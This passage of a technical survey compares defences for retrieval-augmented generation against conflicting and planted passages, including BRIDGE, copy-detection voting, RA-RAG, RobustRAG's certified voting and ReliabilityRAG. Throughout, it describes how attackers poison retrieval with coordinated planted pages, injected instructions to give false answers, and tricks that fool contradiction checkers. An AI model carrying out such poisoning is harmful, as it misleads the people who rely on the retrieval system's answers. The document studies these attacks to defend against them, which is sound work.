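BRIDGE, which Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) presented in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, weights retrieval and the model's memory before collecting any further evidence. A component called the allocator reads the question and assigns a percentage to each source, r for retrieval and g for memory, with r + g = 100%. A question about the processor in the iPhone 16 might get 80% for retrieval and 20% for memory, since the answer is probably too new for the model to know.

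The weights are first used to set how many sub-questions the model searches for and how many it answers from memory. The model breaks the question into n sub-questions, sends the first r × n to the retriever and answers the first g × n from memory, rounding both numbers up. With five sub-questions, r = 0.8 and g = 0.2, it runs four searches and answers one sub-question from memory.

BRIDGE then compares this new text with the text it started from, using a score that combines shared words with similarity of meaning. If memory and retrieval match each other well, the model uses both. Otherwise the system computes a trust score for each:

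T(retrieval) = r × [S₃ + (1 − S₂)]

T(memory) = g × [S₂ + (1 − S₃)]

S₃ measures how well newly retrieved text matches the original passages, and S₂ does the same for the model's recollections. Each source's score rises when that source is consistent with itself and when the other is not. If memory scores higher, the system follows memory when its score exceeds 0.5 and otherwise refuses to answer. If retrieval scores at least as high as memory, the system follows retrieval when its score reaches 1.1 and refuses when it is below 0.5. For scores in between, the system revises its sub-questions and tries again, refusing after three unsuccessful attempts.

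If r = 0.8, S₃ = 0.9 and S₂ = 0.3, retrieval scores 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 and wins. If the model's recollections were as consistent as the web pages, with S₂ also at 0.9, the score would fall to 0.8 and the system would try again. Whenever the two sources are equally consistent, retrieval's score equals r, which can never reach the 1.1 needed to win. BRIDGE is cautious about passages by design. Anyone can work out why it made a given choice, which is not possible with Astute RAG.

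The consistency scores are vulnerable to coordinated misinformation, however. If an attacker's pages dominate both the original results and the new searches, S₃ rises, which increases trust in retrieval and lowers trust in memory. Passages can also have similar wording but disagree, as with "Everest is the highest mountain" and "Fuji is the highest mountain." That may explain why BRIDGE's most common mistake on questions with corrupted passages was to treat memory and retrieval as agreeing. Dai and colleagues had made those passages by swapping only one name for another.

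On its own test set, BRIDGE answered correctly 77.9% of the time with GPT-3.5, compared with 64.3% for Astute RAG. With Qwen 72B, the scores were 85.5% and 66.3%. Much of this gap comes from refusals. On about 30% of the questions, both sources were wrong and the correct response was "I don't know". Astute RAG has no explicit final refusal step and refused only about 3% of the time, so it could hardly have scored above 73%. BRIDGE's allocator had also trained on questions from the same collection, where questions about recent facts reliably needed retrieval and timeless ones mostly did not. BRIDGE still led on three outside test sets, by 2.5 to 29 points with these two models. In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the "memory" as text, often generated from the correct answer, so the results show how well BRIDGE chooses between two given texts, not how well it handles what a model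 actually recalls.

### Successors from 2026

In ConflictRAG, a model scores each passage from 0 to 1 on five explicit criteria: authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other passages. A formula then gives more weight to criteria on which the passages' scores differ more, and none to a criterion on which they all score alike. Authority got the highest weight, 0.312, followed by recency at 0.245. On 200 factual conflicts with human-checked answers, this method picked the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when the model chose directly and 71.2% with equal weights.

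The gain over direct choice is about nine conflicts out of 200. The formula gives more weight to criteria that separate the passages, whether or not they separate true from false, so an attacker who puts fresh dates on planted pages makes recency count for more. The ConflictRAG team warns that the consistency criterion may favour an incorrect majority, and removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.1%. A bigger weakness for this report's purposes is that the system favours the retrieved passages whenever they conflict with the model's memory.

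Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed procedure can be best everywhere, because the right choice depends on how often the retrieved material is correct. Call that share π. If a method scores S(1) when the context is right and S(0) when it is wrong, its average is a straight line:

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

They tested this by keeping each question the same and changing only the facts supplied with it, which came from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Using the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Astute RAG scored 40 with right contexts and −8 with wrong ones. Methods that follow the context, or leave the choice to the model, scored 64 to 72 with right contexts and −57 to −74 with wrong ones. Compared with a typical method of this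 kind, which would score 70 and −65, Astute RAG does better when fewer than about two thirds of the contexts are right. This was not a test of grouping as such, because a short list of database facts gives the model much less to sort than ten web pages.

Their own system has the model write notes on what it knows, including which supplied facts it disputes. It does this six times and counts how often each note recurs. Trained components turn the notes into a probability for each candidate answer, and the system answers only if the best one exceeds 50%. The operator supplies π, which shifts the odds of any answer taken from the context:

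new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of training contexts that were right, 0.25. An answer with a probability of 60% has odds of 1.5. If the operator expects only 10% of contexts to be right, the odds fall to 0.5 and the probability to 33%, so the system will not give that answer. If the operator expects 75% to be right, the probability rises to 93%.

With the correct π, the system scored 45.3 overall, against 21.7 for Astute RAG. On a separate test with preregistered hypotheses, the two systems tied, and on legal questions where the model knew little, simply reading the context did better than the new system. The correct π is also hard to know in practice. An operator might estimate an average from past questions, but attackers choose their targets, so nine in ten contexts could be sound across the whole service while every passage about one company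 is planted.

Pham and Tran's notes also weaken the case for keeping passages away from the model during recall, because their model can see the supplied facts while it writes the notes. On questions it could answer unaided, the model answered correctly only 8.2% of the time when given a wrong context and an ordinary prompt, compared with 67.0% when it wrote the notes. Asking the model to list its disagreements apparently recovers much of the knowledge it would otherwise leave unused. However, an instruction hidden in a web page could still affect the notes.

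*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that starts from an answer and splits it into single claims. For each claim, the system picks out the passages that support it and those that refute it, then marks the claim as supported or refuted, or abstains. This suits passages that contain several facts, because the same passage can be sorted under more than one claim. In the *Titanic* example, Astute RAG had to put one document in two groups for this reason.

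*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) moves the whole comparison into training. Its method, TRACE, has several models debate questions on which memory and passages may conflict, then uses the right, wrong and changed answers from those debates to retrain the model that will answer users. That model needs no extra calls, but it produces no groups or document numbers to inspect, and the operator must be able to retrain it. Huang and colleagues left out every question on which neither memory nor the passages supported the right answer, so the training does not teach the model to decline when both fail.

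## When agreement between passages is evidence

Suppose a search on the *Chipmunks* question returns two genuine passages naming Jason Lee, three planted ones naming Zachary Levi, and others that are irrelevant. Levi leads three to two, but how strongly that lead supports him as the answer depends mostly on whether the three passages count as three pieces of evidence or one.

### The calculation

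Suppose that one of the two names is correct, that both start out equally likely, and that passages of this kind are right 80% of the time. A passage will then name Levi 80% of the time if he is the answer and 20% of the time if Lee is, so each independent passage multiplies the odds of the name it gives by 4. The three passages naming Levi multiply his odds by 64, and the two naming Lee divide them by 16. This leaves odds of 4 to 1 in favor of Levi, the false answer, which is a probability of 80%.

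Now suppose one person wrote all three Levi passages. The second and third add no evidence, because that person would have repeated the name whether or not it was true. The three passages together multiply Levi's odds by 4, the two Lee passages still divide them by 16, and the probability of Levi, the false answer, falls to 20%. The system only has to know that the passages share an author to make this correction. It can still treat that author as an ordinary source who is right 80% of the time.

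The model's memory enters in the same way. If it names Lee, and recollections of this kind are right 70% of the time, it divides Levi's odds by 7/3. The two figures become about 63% and 10%. The table gives Levi's probability for other cases, always with two honest passages for Lee:

| The model's memory | Three planted passages, counted separately | Five planted passages, counted separately | Planted passages counted once |
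|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 80% | 98% | 20% |
| Names Lee (70% reliable) | 63% | 96% | 10% |
| Names Levi (70% reliable) | 90% | 99% | 37% |

The model's memory makes almost no difference when the five passages are counted separately. When they count as one, Lee has the most support even if the model remembers the wrong actor.

In general form, for two answers A and B:

odds of A against B = [m / (1 − m)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(a − b)

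Here a and b are the numbers of independent sources for each answer, p is the chance that a source is right, and m is the probability of A based on memory alone (50% if memory favors neither answer). Only the difference a − b matters, so a split of 51 to 50 is no stronger evidence than 3 to 2. If p is 50%, agreement is not evidence either way, and if p is below 50%, agreement is evidence against the answer.

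*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the same rule for votes without memory and an example of how easily people could misread a majority. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on majority votes, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to an odd number of voters who choose independently between two options, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it, the majority becomes more likely to be right as voters are added, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three, 94.2%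 in a group of five, and 98.0% in a group of nine.

Web pages seldom meet the independence condition. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between whether one voter is right and whether another is. Ten passages with a correlation of 0.5 count as much as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more passages can't raise that number above 1/γ, which is 2. The formula is based on how much the share of correct votes varies, so it is only a rough guide to the majority's accuracy.

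Sources can be correlated even if none of them draws on the others. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors normally see a single body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, even a thousand careful jurors will tend to make the same mistake. Similarly, twenty news sites that each rewrite one press release will tend to repeat any errors in it.

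Asking several language models what they recall has the same problem. The panel of nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was, as the title indicates, equivalent to about two independent voters.

### Copying between sources

False stories spread by copying long before chatbots. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes how to detect copying and discount it.

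Their main clue is shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources seldom make the same error. If each source errs with probability ε, and n wrong answers are equally likely, two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability ε²/n. If one source copies a fraction c of its entries from the other, the probability is:

cε + (1 − c)ε²/n

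With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, the probability of a shared error is 0.4% under independence and 16.1% under copying. Each shared error multiplies the odds of copying over independence by about 40, whereas a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

The method then counts sources one at a time and gives each a vote equal to the probability that it did not copy from those already counted:

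I(S) = Π (1 − c × P(S and S₀ are dependent))

The product is over S₀, the set of sources already counted. If the three Levi passages came from sites that almost certainly copy one another, and c is 0.8, their votes would be 1, 0.2 and 0.04, for a total of 1.24 instead of 3. Levi's probability would then be 26%, close to the 20% for a single author.

Dong and colleagues also weight each vote by ln(nA / (1 − A)), where A is the source's accuracy and n is the number of possible wrong answers. With one possible wrong answer and 80% accuracy, this is ln 4, as in the calculation above. With ten, each vote multiplies the odds by 40, because independent sources would rarely settle on the same wrong answer, though planted passages do so by design. Counting the three Levi passages separately would now make him about 98% likely, so mistaking copies for independent sources distorts the result even more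 on open-ended questions.

Finding shared errors requires knowing the truth, which in turn requires discounting copies, so the method alternates between detecting copies and estimating the truth until its answers stop changing. The team tested it on author lists from 877 online bookstores and checked the results for 100 books against their covers. Plain voting was right for 71% of the books, weighting by accuracy alone for 79%, discounting copies alone for 83%, and doing both for 87%. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, accuracy weighting without copy detection did worse than plain voting. Copied errors can win the vote, and the sources that supplied them then look accurate and gain weight.

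The researchers also simulated deliberate falsification by adding falsifiers to 25 other sources, only five of which were independent. Even 1,000 falsifiers that copied everything from one another could not get a single false value accepted. But four were enough to get one accepted when the group's leader was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of its entries and filled in the rest at random. Getting five false values accepted took more than 700 falsifiers.

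Planting one false answer to one question is close to the case that needed only four. Sites that are accurate on every other subject show no pattern of shared errors, and a search for a single question may give the system only one claim per site to compare.

The wording of the passages may still reveal a common author, but not always. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, prove that a method that uses only the text can recover shared origins without error only if the same text never arises from different origins. For example, three reporters working separately could write the same passages as one person writing under three names. The origin also has to be judged claim by claim, since two articles may take one figure from the same laboratory and still contain separate evidence on another point.

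### How models treat repeated evidence

A model that reads all the passages at once does not make these corrections by itself. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten documents opposing their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of one document changed the answer on 69.8% to 76.5% of the questions, and distinct documents changed it on 62.9% to 67.6%. The odds calculation implies that distinct documents should have been far more persuasive. In a set-up closer to an attack in which some honest passages remain, the input already included one document on each side. Repetition then had less effect on the largest open model, Llama 3.1 70B, but the reduction was not consistent across smaller models.

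Liu, Zhou and Wang split 160 words from one source into four records without changing the words. This made four small open models 10 to 33 percentage points more likely to choose the answer those words supported. Some of the increase came from the extra headers and separators, because it shrank to between 1 and 13 points when the formatting was identical.

The opposite error, treating separate sources as copies, also does harm. Combining four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. In the *Chipmunks* example, a system that correctly merges the Levi passages but also mistakes the two Lee passages for copies gives Levi and Lee one vote each, and Levi's probability rises from 20% to 50%.

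### Why memory is only partly independent

The calculation treats the model's memory as independent of the passages. If the model learned Lee's name in training from the same two honest pages that the search returns, the calculation counts those pages twice. A rough correction is to give memory a fractional weight, as Dong and colleagues do with suspected copiers. If the model's memory assigns Lee a 70% probability and counts at half weight, the probability of Levi is 72% when the planted passages count separately and 14% when they count as one. At full weight, the probabilities are 63% and 10%.

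The overlap can also help an attacker. If planted pages were online before the model's training data was collected, the model may have memorised the false answer it learned from them, and its memory would then appear to confirm those same pages.

The value of m should come from how often the model's recollections are right on similar questions, because its stated confidence is unreliable. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the counts from Artificial Analysis' test give about 92%. A recollection that reliable would cut Levi's probability from 80% to 26%, even with all three planted passages counted separately. But the model gave no full answer to about 37% of the questions, and when it recalls no answer, Levi's probability stays at 80%. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027) observes that memory is least informative when the model lacks the answer and therefore needs retrieval.

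### Weighting sources by their record

Some sources are right more often than others, and a system with a record of their accuracy can give the better ones more weight. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RA-RAG that does this. The model answers the question from each source separately, a filter discards answers that the source's documents do not support, and the system groups answers with the same meaning. Each group's score is the sum of its sources' weights.

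RA-RAG estimates the weights beforehand from a set of fact-checking questions, without human labels:

1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. The sources vote on each question, and the system treats the winning answer as true.
3. Each source's reliability w is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out questions on which it had nothing to say.
4. Its new weight is Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and the process repeats from step 2 until the weights settle.

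With nine sources, a source that matches the winning answer 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matches it 10% of the time gets −0.1.

The system must therefore know which source each passage came from, and it needs enough questions that several sources cover. Simulations used 200 such questions and nine sources, each correct either 90% or 10% of the time. When seven of the nine were unreliable, RA-RAG with Llama 3 8B answered 55.8% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 32.7% when every source's vote counted equally. RA-RAG matched a version that was given the true reliabilities.

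That result is striking given that seven of the nine sources were bad, but the bad sources were not coordinated. Each gave a wrong answer chosen at random from nine, so they mostly contradicted one another and the two good sources could still stand out. If all seven had given the same wrong answers, they would probably have won most of the first votes and received high weights, much as the copiers did in Dong and colleagues' simulation.

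The estimates were fairly close for real sources. Hwang and colleagues checked claims by two politicians and an account on X against Google News. They estimated reliabilities of 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% from fact-checks. Google News had less coverage of the X account's recent posts, and the same problem would arise with specialised subjects. A new website has no record from which to estimate its reliability, and an account's good record doesn't make its posts reliable if someone hacks it.

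### What passages alone cannot settle

Xiang and colleagues limit their problem to cases where useful honest passages outnumber planted ones. If an attacker can write anything, the same limit applies to every method that relies only on the passages.

The two-against-three example shows why. The attacker can make the Levi passages read exactly like honest ones. The same five texts could then have come about if Levi did play the part, three honest writers reported it, and someone planted the two passages naming Lee. A method that uses only the texts must give the same answer in both cases. If it succeeds whenever honest passages are in the majority, that answer is "Levi", which is wrong in the original example.

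Irrelevant passages do not count towards the honest side. At the 30% retrieval precision that Wang and colleagues measured, ten passages contain about three useful ones, so three planted passages among the other seven are enough to match them in number. Even if planted pages are a tiny share of the whole collection, a retriever can select enough of them to form a majority of the few passages the model reads. Honest passages must at least outnumber planted ones, and methods with a provable guarantee need a wider margin.

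Besides memory, Xiang and colleagues exclude search rank and dates, because attackers can manipulate them. If the system has information that attackers cannot manipulate, such as the verified publisher of each passage, it can give each publisher one vote. An attacker then has to control more publishers, because writing more pages adds no votes. Domain names are poor proof of a publisher's identity, since one person can register dozens.

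A model's memory, if trustworthy, adds a fixed amount of evidence. A recollection that is right 70% of the time is worth about 0.6 of a passage that is right 80% of the time, and one that is right 92% of the time is worth about 1.8 such passages. An attacker can cancel either recollection by planting one or two more pages, unless the system also limits how much each source counts.

Even grouping passages by agreement and checking them against the model's own knowledge would not have settled whether Daejon Love played for the 49ers, because the model had no information about him and no page directly contradicted the claim. Starting from even odds, counting three of his profiles separately would make the claim 98% likely, and counting them as one source would still leave it at 80%. To go below 80%, the system would have had to treat his absence from the official roster as evidence against the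 claim.

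## Fixed groups and counted votes with a provable guarantee

As long as useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones, it is sometimes possible to prove that no planted text can change the answer to a given question. RobustRAG, built by Xiang and colleagues, was the first system to offer such proofs for free-form answers. It puts the retrieved passages into fixed groups by rank, regardless of their content. The model answers the question from each group in a separate call, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. The system then combines the answers under a rule that caps each answer's influence.

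By default, each of RobustRAG's groups holds a single passage.

### A lead that planted votes cannot overturn

The guarantee is easiest to see with a multiple-choice question. Suppose the question asks for the highest mountain, and the options are Everest, K2, Fuji and Kangchenjunga. The model reads each of ten passages alone and picks an option or abstains, and the option with the most votes wins. An attacker who plants one passage displaces the lowest-ranked honest one, leaving nine. If the model picks Everest for six of those, picks K2 for one and abstains on two, Everest leads by five votes. The planted passage can add only one vote, so Everest wins whatever that passage contains.

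In general, the leading answer is safe if

a − b > k′

Here a and b are the votes that the leading answer and the runner-up get from untouched passages, and k′ is the number of planted passages.

With five planted passages out of ten, no question can pass this test. Even if all five untouched passages vote for Everest, the attacker's five votes produce a tie. In ordinary retrieval, Everest gets fewer votes than that because irrelevant passages abstain.

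The rule does not have to detect copies among planted passages because it already allows each one a full vote. However, an error copied between honest sites can still win the vote.

### Counting keywords

Most questions come without a list of options, and a simple vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Everest" as different answers. RobustRAG's keyword method gets around this by counting words:

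1. The model answers from each group alone or writes "I don't know". The number of groups that answered is n.
2. A program extracts keywords from each answer, mainly names, nouns, numbers and adjectives, along with short phrases made of them. A keyword counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
3. The system keeps the keywords whose count is at least μ = min(αn, β), where α and β are settings that the operator chooses.
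4. The model receives the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without any passages, and writes the final answer.

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. Suppose six untouched passages lead the model to answer "Everest" and one planted passage leads it to answer "Fuji". Seven groups have produced answers, so the threshold is 1.4, the smaller of 0.2 × 7 and 3. "Everest" has a count of 6 and is kept, while "Fuji" has a count of 1 and is removed. If the attacker plants a second passage for "Fuji", eight groups produce answers and the threshold rises to 1.6, but the count for "Fuji" rises to 2, so the word is kept.

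A name that survives may still not be chosen in the last step. The model is given both names there, but not the fact that six answers contained one and only two contained the other. The prompt describes the keywords as a "word suggestion provided by experts". Without the counts, the model presumably relies on what it learned about mountains in training.

These settings are weak against more than one planted passage. With ten passages and α at 0.2, the threshold is at most 2, so a new word that two planted passages agree on always meets it. Raising α to 0.3 would put the threshold at 2.4 in the example and remove "Fuji" again, but a higher threshold also removes correct words that appear in only a couple of untouched answers. Even a single planted passage can add a new word when few passages produce an answer. With four untouched answers and one planted, the threshold is 1, so a word that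 appears only in the planted answer meets it.

### How a question gets its certificate

Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer provably stays correct whatever an attacker writes in a stated number of planted passages. Researchers compute it on test questions whose answers they know. They assume that the attacker knows the defence, its settings, the model's weights and the question.

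The infinitely many texts an attacker could write can change the list of surviving keywords in only a few ways. In the earlier example with one planted passage, suppose that all six honest answers contain "Everest" and one also contains "Himalayas". "Everest" always survives because an injected passage cannot lower its count, and a new word such as "Fuji" never survives. The attacker can only affect whether "Himalayas" survives, by getting the planted passage to produce it too and so raising its count from 1 to 2. The final prompt therefore contains either "Everest" alone or both words. If the model answers correctly from both lists, the question counts as certified.

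Each additional word in this middle range doubles the number of possible lists. Beyond 15 such words, or about 33,000 lists, the procedure stops and counts the question as a failure.

An implementation based on the published pseudocode should also check that the threshold exceeds the number of planted passages, and count the question as a failure if it doesn't. The pseudocode tries only combinations of words from the honest answers, but at a lower threshold the attacker can add any word. The experiments probably included this check, since certified accuracy fell to zero at five planted passages out of ten, which the pseudocode alone would not guarantee.

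### Building the answer token by token

A handful of keywords is a poor basis for a paragraph-length answer, so RobustRAG has a second method that chooses the answer one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a language model gives every possible next token a probability. RobustRAG gets these probabilities from each group separately and adds them up. If the top token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a margin η, RobustRAG writes the top token. Otherwise it writes the token that the model predicts without any retrieved passages.

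No probability exceeds 1, so each planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. The outcome at each step therefore depends on the lead that the top token has among the untouched passages:

| Lead among untouched passages | What the system writes |
|---|---|
| More than η + k′ | Always the leading token |
| Above the difference between η and k′, up to η + k′ | The leading token or the no-retrieval token, and the attacker can influence which |
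| Above zero, up to η − k′ | Always the no-retrieval token |
| Anything else | No guarantee |

To certify an answer, the procedure follows both branches whenever the second row applies and scores the worst complete answer it finds.

Xiang and colleagues exclude the model's memory except through the no-retrieval token. For short answers they set the margin η to 0, so the fallback applies only to exact ties and memory has little effect. For biographies they tried margins of 1 and 4. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, increasing the margin from 1 to 4 lowered the quality score without an attack from 71.2 to 63.4 out of 100 but raised the certified score from about 45.6 to 51.2. The certified score rose because the system took more of its text from memory, which an attacker could not change, and less from the passages.

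### What RobustRAG achieved

The main tests used ten retrieved passages, one of them planted, and language models from 2023. Xiang and colleagues sampled 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, and retrieved passages with Google. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, the keyword method had a clean accuracy of 71%, compared with 69% for undefended RAG. The keyword method's certified accuracy was 38%.

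| Model and questions | Memory alone | Keywords, clean | Keywords, certified | Token by token, clean | Token by token, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 8% | 71% | 38% | 62% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 30% | 61% | 26% | 62% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | 2% | 64% | 34% | 61% | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 10% | 56% | 31% | 53% | 36% |

A certified accuracy of 38% means that the method provably answers 38% of the questions correctly under attack. The other 62% lack that proof, but the method may still answer them correctly. When the team planted an instruction to give a false answer, or a text arguing for one, the keyword method was still right 72% of the time. Undefended RAG was right 5% of the time against the planted instruction and 16% against the planted text. Against the strongest possible attacker, the keyword method's accuracy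 on these questions must lie between 38% and 72%.

A model that answers from memory reads no passages, so planted ones cannot mislead it. Its accuracy from memory is therefore guaranteed in the same sense as the certified figures, which makes it a useful comparison. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B was right 30% of the time from memory, slightly above either certified figure. Its biographies from memory scored 59.4, also above the best certified score of 51.2. For this model, then, the provable protection helped most on recent news, where memory was nearly useless. A current model knows far more, which makes memory harder to beat, but it may also read single passages better, so more of its answers could be certified.

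Multiple-choice questions were much easier to certify. Mistral-7B had a clean accuracy of 81% and a certified accuracy of 71% on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA. Its certified accuracy stayed above 50% with three planted passages.

All these figures assume that planted passages push out the lowest-ranked honest ones. An attacker who can alter existing pages may be able to replace the most useful passage instead. With one altered passage, Mistral-7B's certified accuracy fell from 38% to 28% for the keyword method on RealtimeQA, and from 29% to 13% for the token-by-token method on Natural Questions. These lower numbers are the better guide for a collection that includes pages anyone can edit.

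### Larger groups

Answering from one passage at a time loses context, and larger groups recover some of it. With single passages, the token-by-token method's clean accuracy on RealtimeQA was seven points lower than undefended RAG's. Using groups of three closed that gap.

Larger groups also mean fewer votes, and one planted passage spoils a whole group. Ten single passages can withstand at most four planted ones, five pairs at most two, and four groups of up to three only one. Putting all ten passages in one group is the same as ordinary RAG.

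The position of a planted passage also affects the grouping, because it shifts every passage ranked below it. Suppose a system pairs up six passages. If the planted passage ranks first, passage 2 is paired with 3, and 4 with 5. If it ranks fifth, 1 is paired with 2, and 3 with 4. The attacker could choose a position that separates passages that belong together, so the proof has to hold for every position.

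Questions that require combining several passages are harder. For "How is Toby Seville related to the character that Jason Lee plays?", one passage might state that Toby is Dave's cousin and another that Lee plays Dave. A model that reads only one of them should write "I don't know", and larger groups help only if the two passages happen to have neighbouring ranks. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest breaking other questions into sub-questions and running the defence on each, but the system would then need a correct answer at every step, and an attacker could choose which step to target.

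### Keeping the largest set without contradictions

Three of the researchers behind RobustRAG also worked on a successor that addresses its weakness with long answers. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe a system that uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to trust, and then gives the full text of those passages to the model. It works as follows:

1. The model answers from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that lead to "I don't know".
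2. A natural language inference model, a small classifier that judges whether one statement contradicts another, checks every pair of answers.
3. The system draws a graph in which each passage is a point and a line joins any two passages whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of passages with no lines between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set.
5. The model answers the question from the passages in that set, all read together.

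In the *Chipmunks* example, passages supporting Jason Lee contradict passages supporting Zachary Levi, so the system keeps the larger set. If the sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked passages. With Lee's passages at ranks 1 and 4 and Levi's at 2 and 3, it keeps Lee's, because it compares the highest-ranked passage in each set first.

Xiang and colleagues excluded rank because attackers can manipulate it, but Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have fought such manipulation for more than two decades, making a top position much harder to get than a lower one. That seems right for "best-selling sedan in the US", where many established sites compete, but less convincing for an obscure name like Daejon Love's, where an attacker may have written most of what there is to find.

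The exact search for the largest set is fast for up to about 20 passages. For longer lists, the system draws many small samples of passages, favouring those ranked higher. It generates an answer from each sample and builds the graph from those answers. In the experiments, it drew 20 samples of two passages each from the top 50.

### The guarantee depends on the contradiction checker

If the checker never errs and honest answers never contradict each other, the honest passages form a set with no contradictions. Any such set that contains a planted passage must exclude all the honest ones, so it has no more members than there are planted passages. The system therefore keeps exactly the honest passages whenever they are in the majority.

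The main theorem allows for some mistakes by the checker. It assumes that the attacker has planted at most a fifth of the passages and that the checker's errors are rare and independent. Under those conditions, the chance that a planted passage gets into the chosen set approaches zero as the number of passages grows. This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it holds only with high probability and covers only which passages the model reads, not whether the answer is correct. If a planted passage does get through, nothing limits its influence on the final call.

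The conditions on the checker are demanding. With ten passages, two of them planted, one version of the theorem's limits requires a false-alarm rate below about 3% on pairs of honest passages and a miss rate below about 23% on real contradictions. The false-alarm limit tightens as passages are added, to about 0.3% with 80 honest passages. But the theorem guarantees near-certainty only for large numbers of passages, and it gives no figure for ten.

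Simulations are more informative at that size. Shen and colleagues generated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, which falsely marked a contradiction in 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. Planted passages almost never got into the largest set until they made up about three of 10 passages, or seven of 20.

But the simulations also assumed independent errors, and an attacker can cause correlated ones. The checker rarely reports a contradiction between "Jason Lee" and "Jason Lee or Zachary Levi", so if a planted passage produces the second answer, the checker can miss the conflict in every comparison. When Shen and colleagues tried this kind of attack on the sampling version, with the planted passage at the top of 50 passages, it got into the final set for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the model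 usually picked the correct answer from the two offered.

The 61.4% is more troubling. For the sampling version, Shen and colleagues give an example in which planted passages hold 10% of the total weight. Each sample of two passages then has a (1 − 0.1)² = 81% chance of being clean, and they calculate at least a 97.86% chance that half or more of the 20 samples are clean. Their weighting gives the top-ranked passage almost exactly 10% of the weight, so the example describes the same situation as the test, in which the planted passage got through most of the time.

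Two things explain much of the gap. First, a limit of one half is enough only with a perfect checker. Under the theorem for imperfect checkers, at most a fifth of the samples may be spoiled, and the chance of meeting that limit falls to about 67%. Second, many of the 50 passages were irrelevant, and once the system discards those, a planted passage at the top accounts for far more than 10% of what remains.

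### ReliabilityRAG's results

Shen and colleagues compared the defences using ten passages, one of which was planted and contained an instruction to give a false answer. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, with the planted passage ranked first or last. The RealtimeQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the biography figures are scores out of 100 from a GPT-4o judge.

| System | RealtimeQA, no attack | Planted first | Planted last | Biographies, no attack | Planted first | Planted last |
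|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended RAG | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Astute RAG | 60 | 45 | 61 | 59.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Under attack, ReliabilityRAG beat RobustRAG by two to six questions out of 100 on the news questions. The margin was large on biographies because its final model call is given whole passages, while RobustRAG's is given a list of keywords. Astute RAG's accuracy depended heavily on the model. With the small Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 66% to 3% on RealtimeQA when the planted passage came first.

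The two teams' scores are not comparable. On the same 100 questions, RobustRAG's keyword method had a clean accuracy of 71% with Mistral-7B in its own paper but 56% in Shen and colleagues' paper. Shen and colleagues reordered the passages and had GPT-4o judge the answers, whereas the RobustRAG team looked for the exact text of the reference answer.

Placing more trust in higher-ranked passages helps when the planted passage ranks low but hurts when it ranks high. In the sampling version with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the attack success rate was about 22% when the planted passage was at the top of 50 passages and about 1% when it was at the bottom. RobustRAG and Astute RAG both had lower attack success rates when the planted passage was at the top.

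One of the team's own tests raises doubts about how much the contradiction checks contribute. They reversed each check's result with a probability of 50%, which made the results random. With ten passages and Mistral-7B, accuracy under attack was still 55% with the planted passage first and 51% with it last, compared with 68% and 60% for the working system and 49% and 12% for undefended RAG. Shen and colleagues present this as graceful degradation, but it also means that most of the gain against low-ranked attacks came from something other than detecting contradictions, probably from passing on fewer passages and favouring the top ranks.

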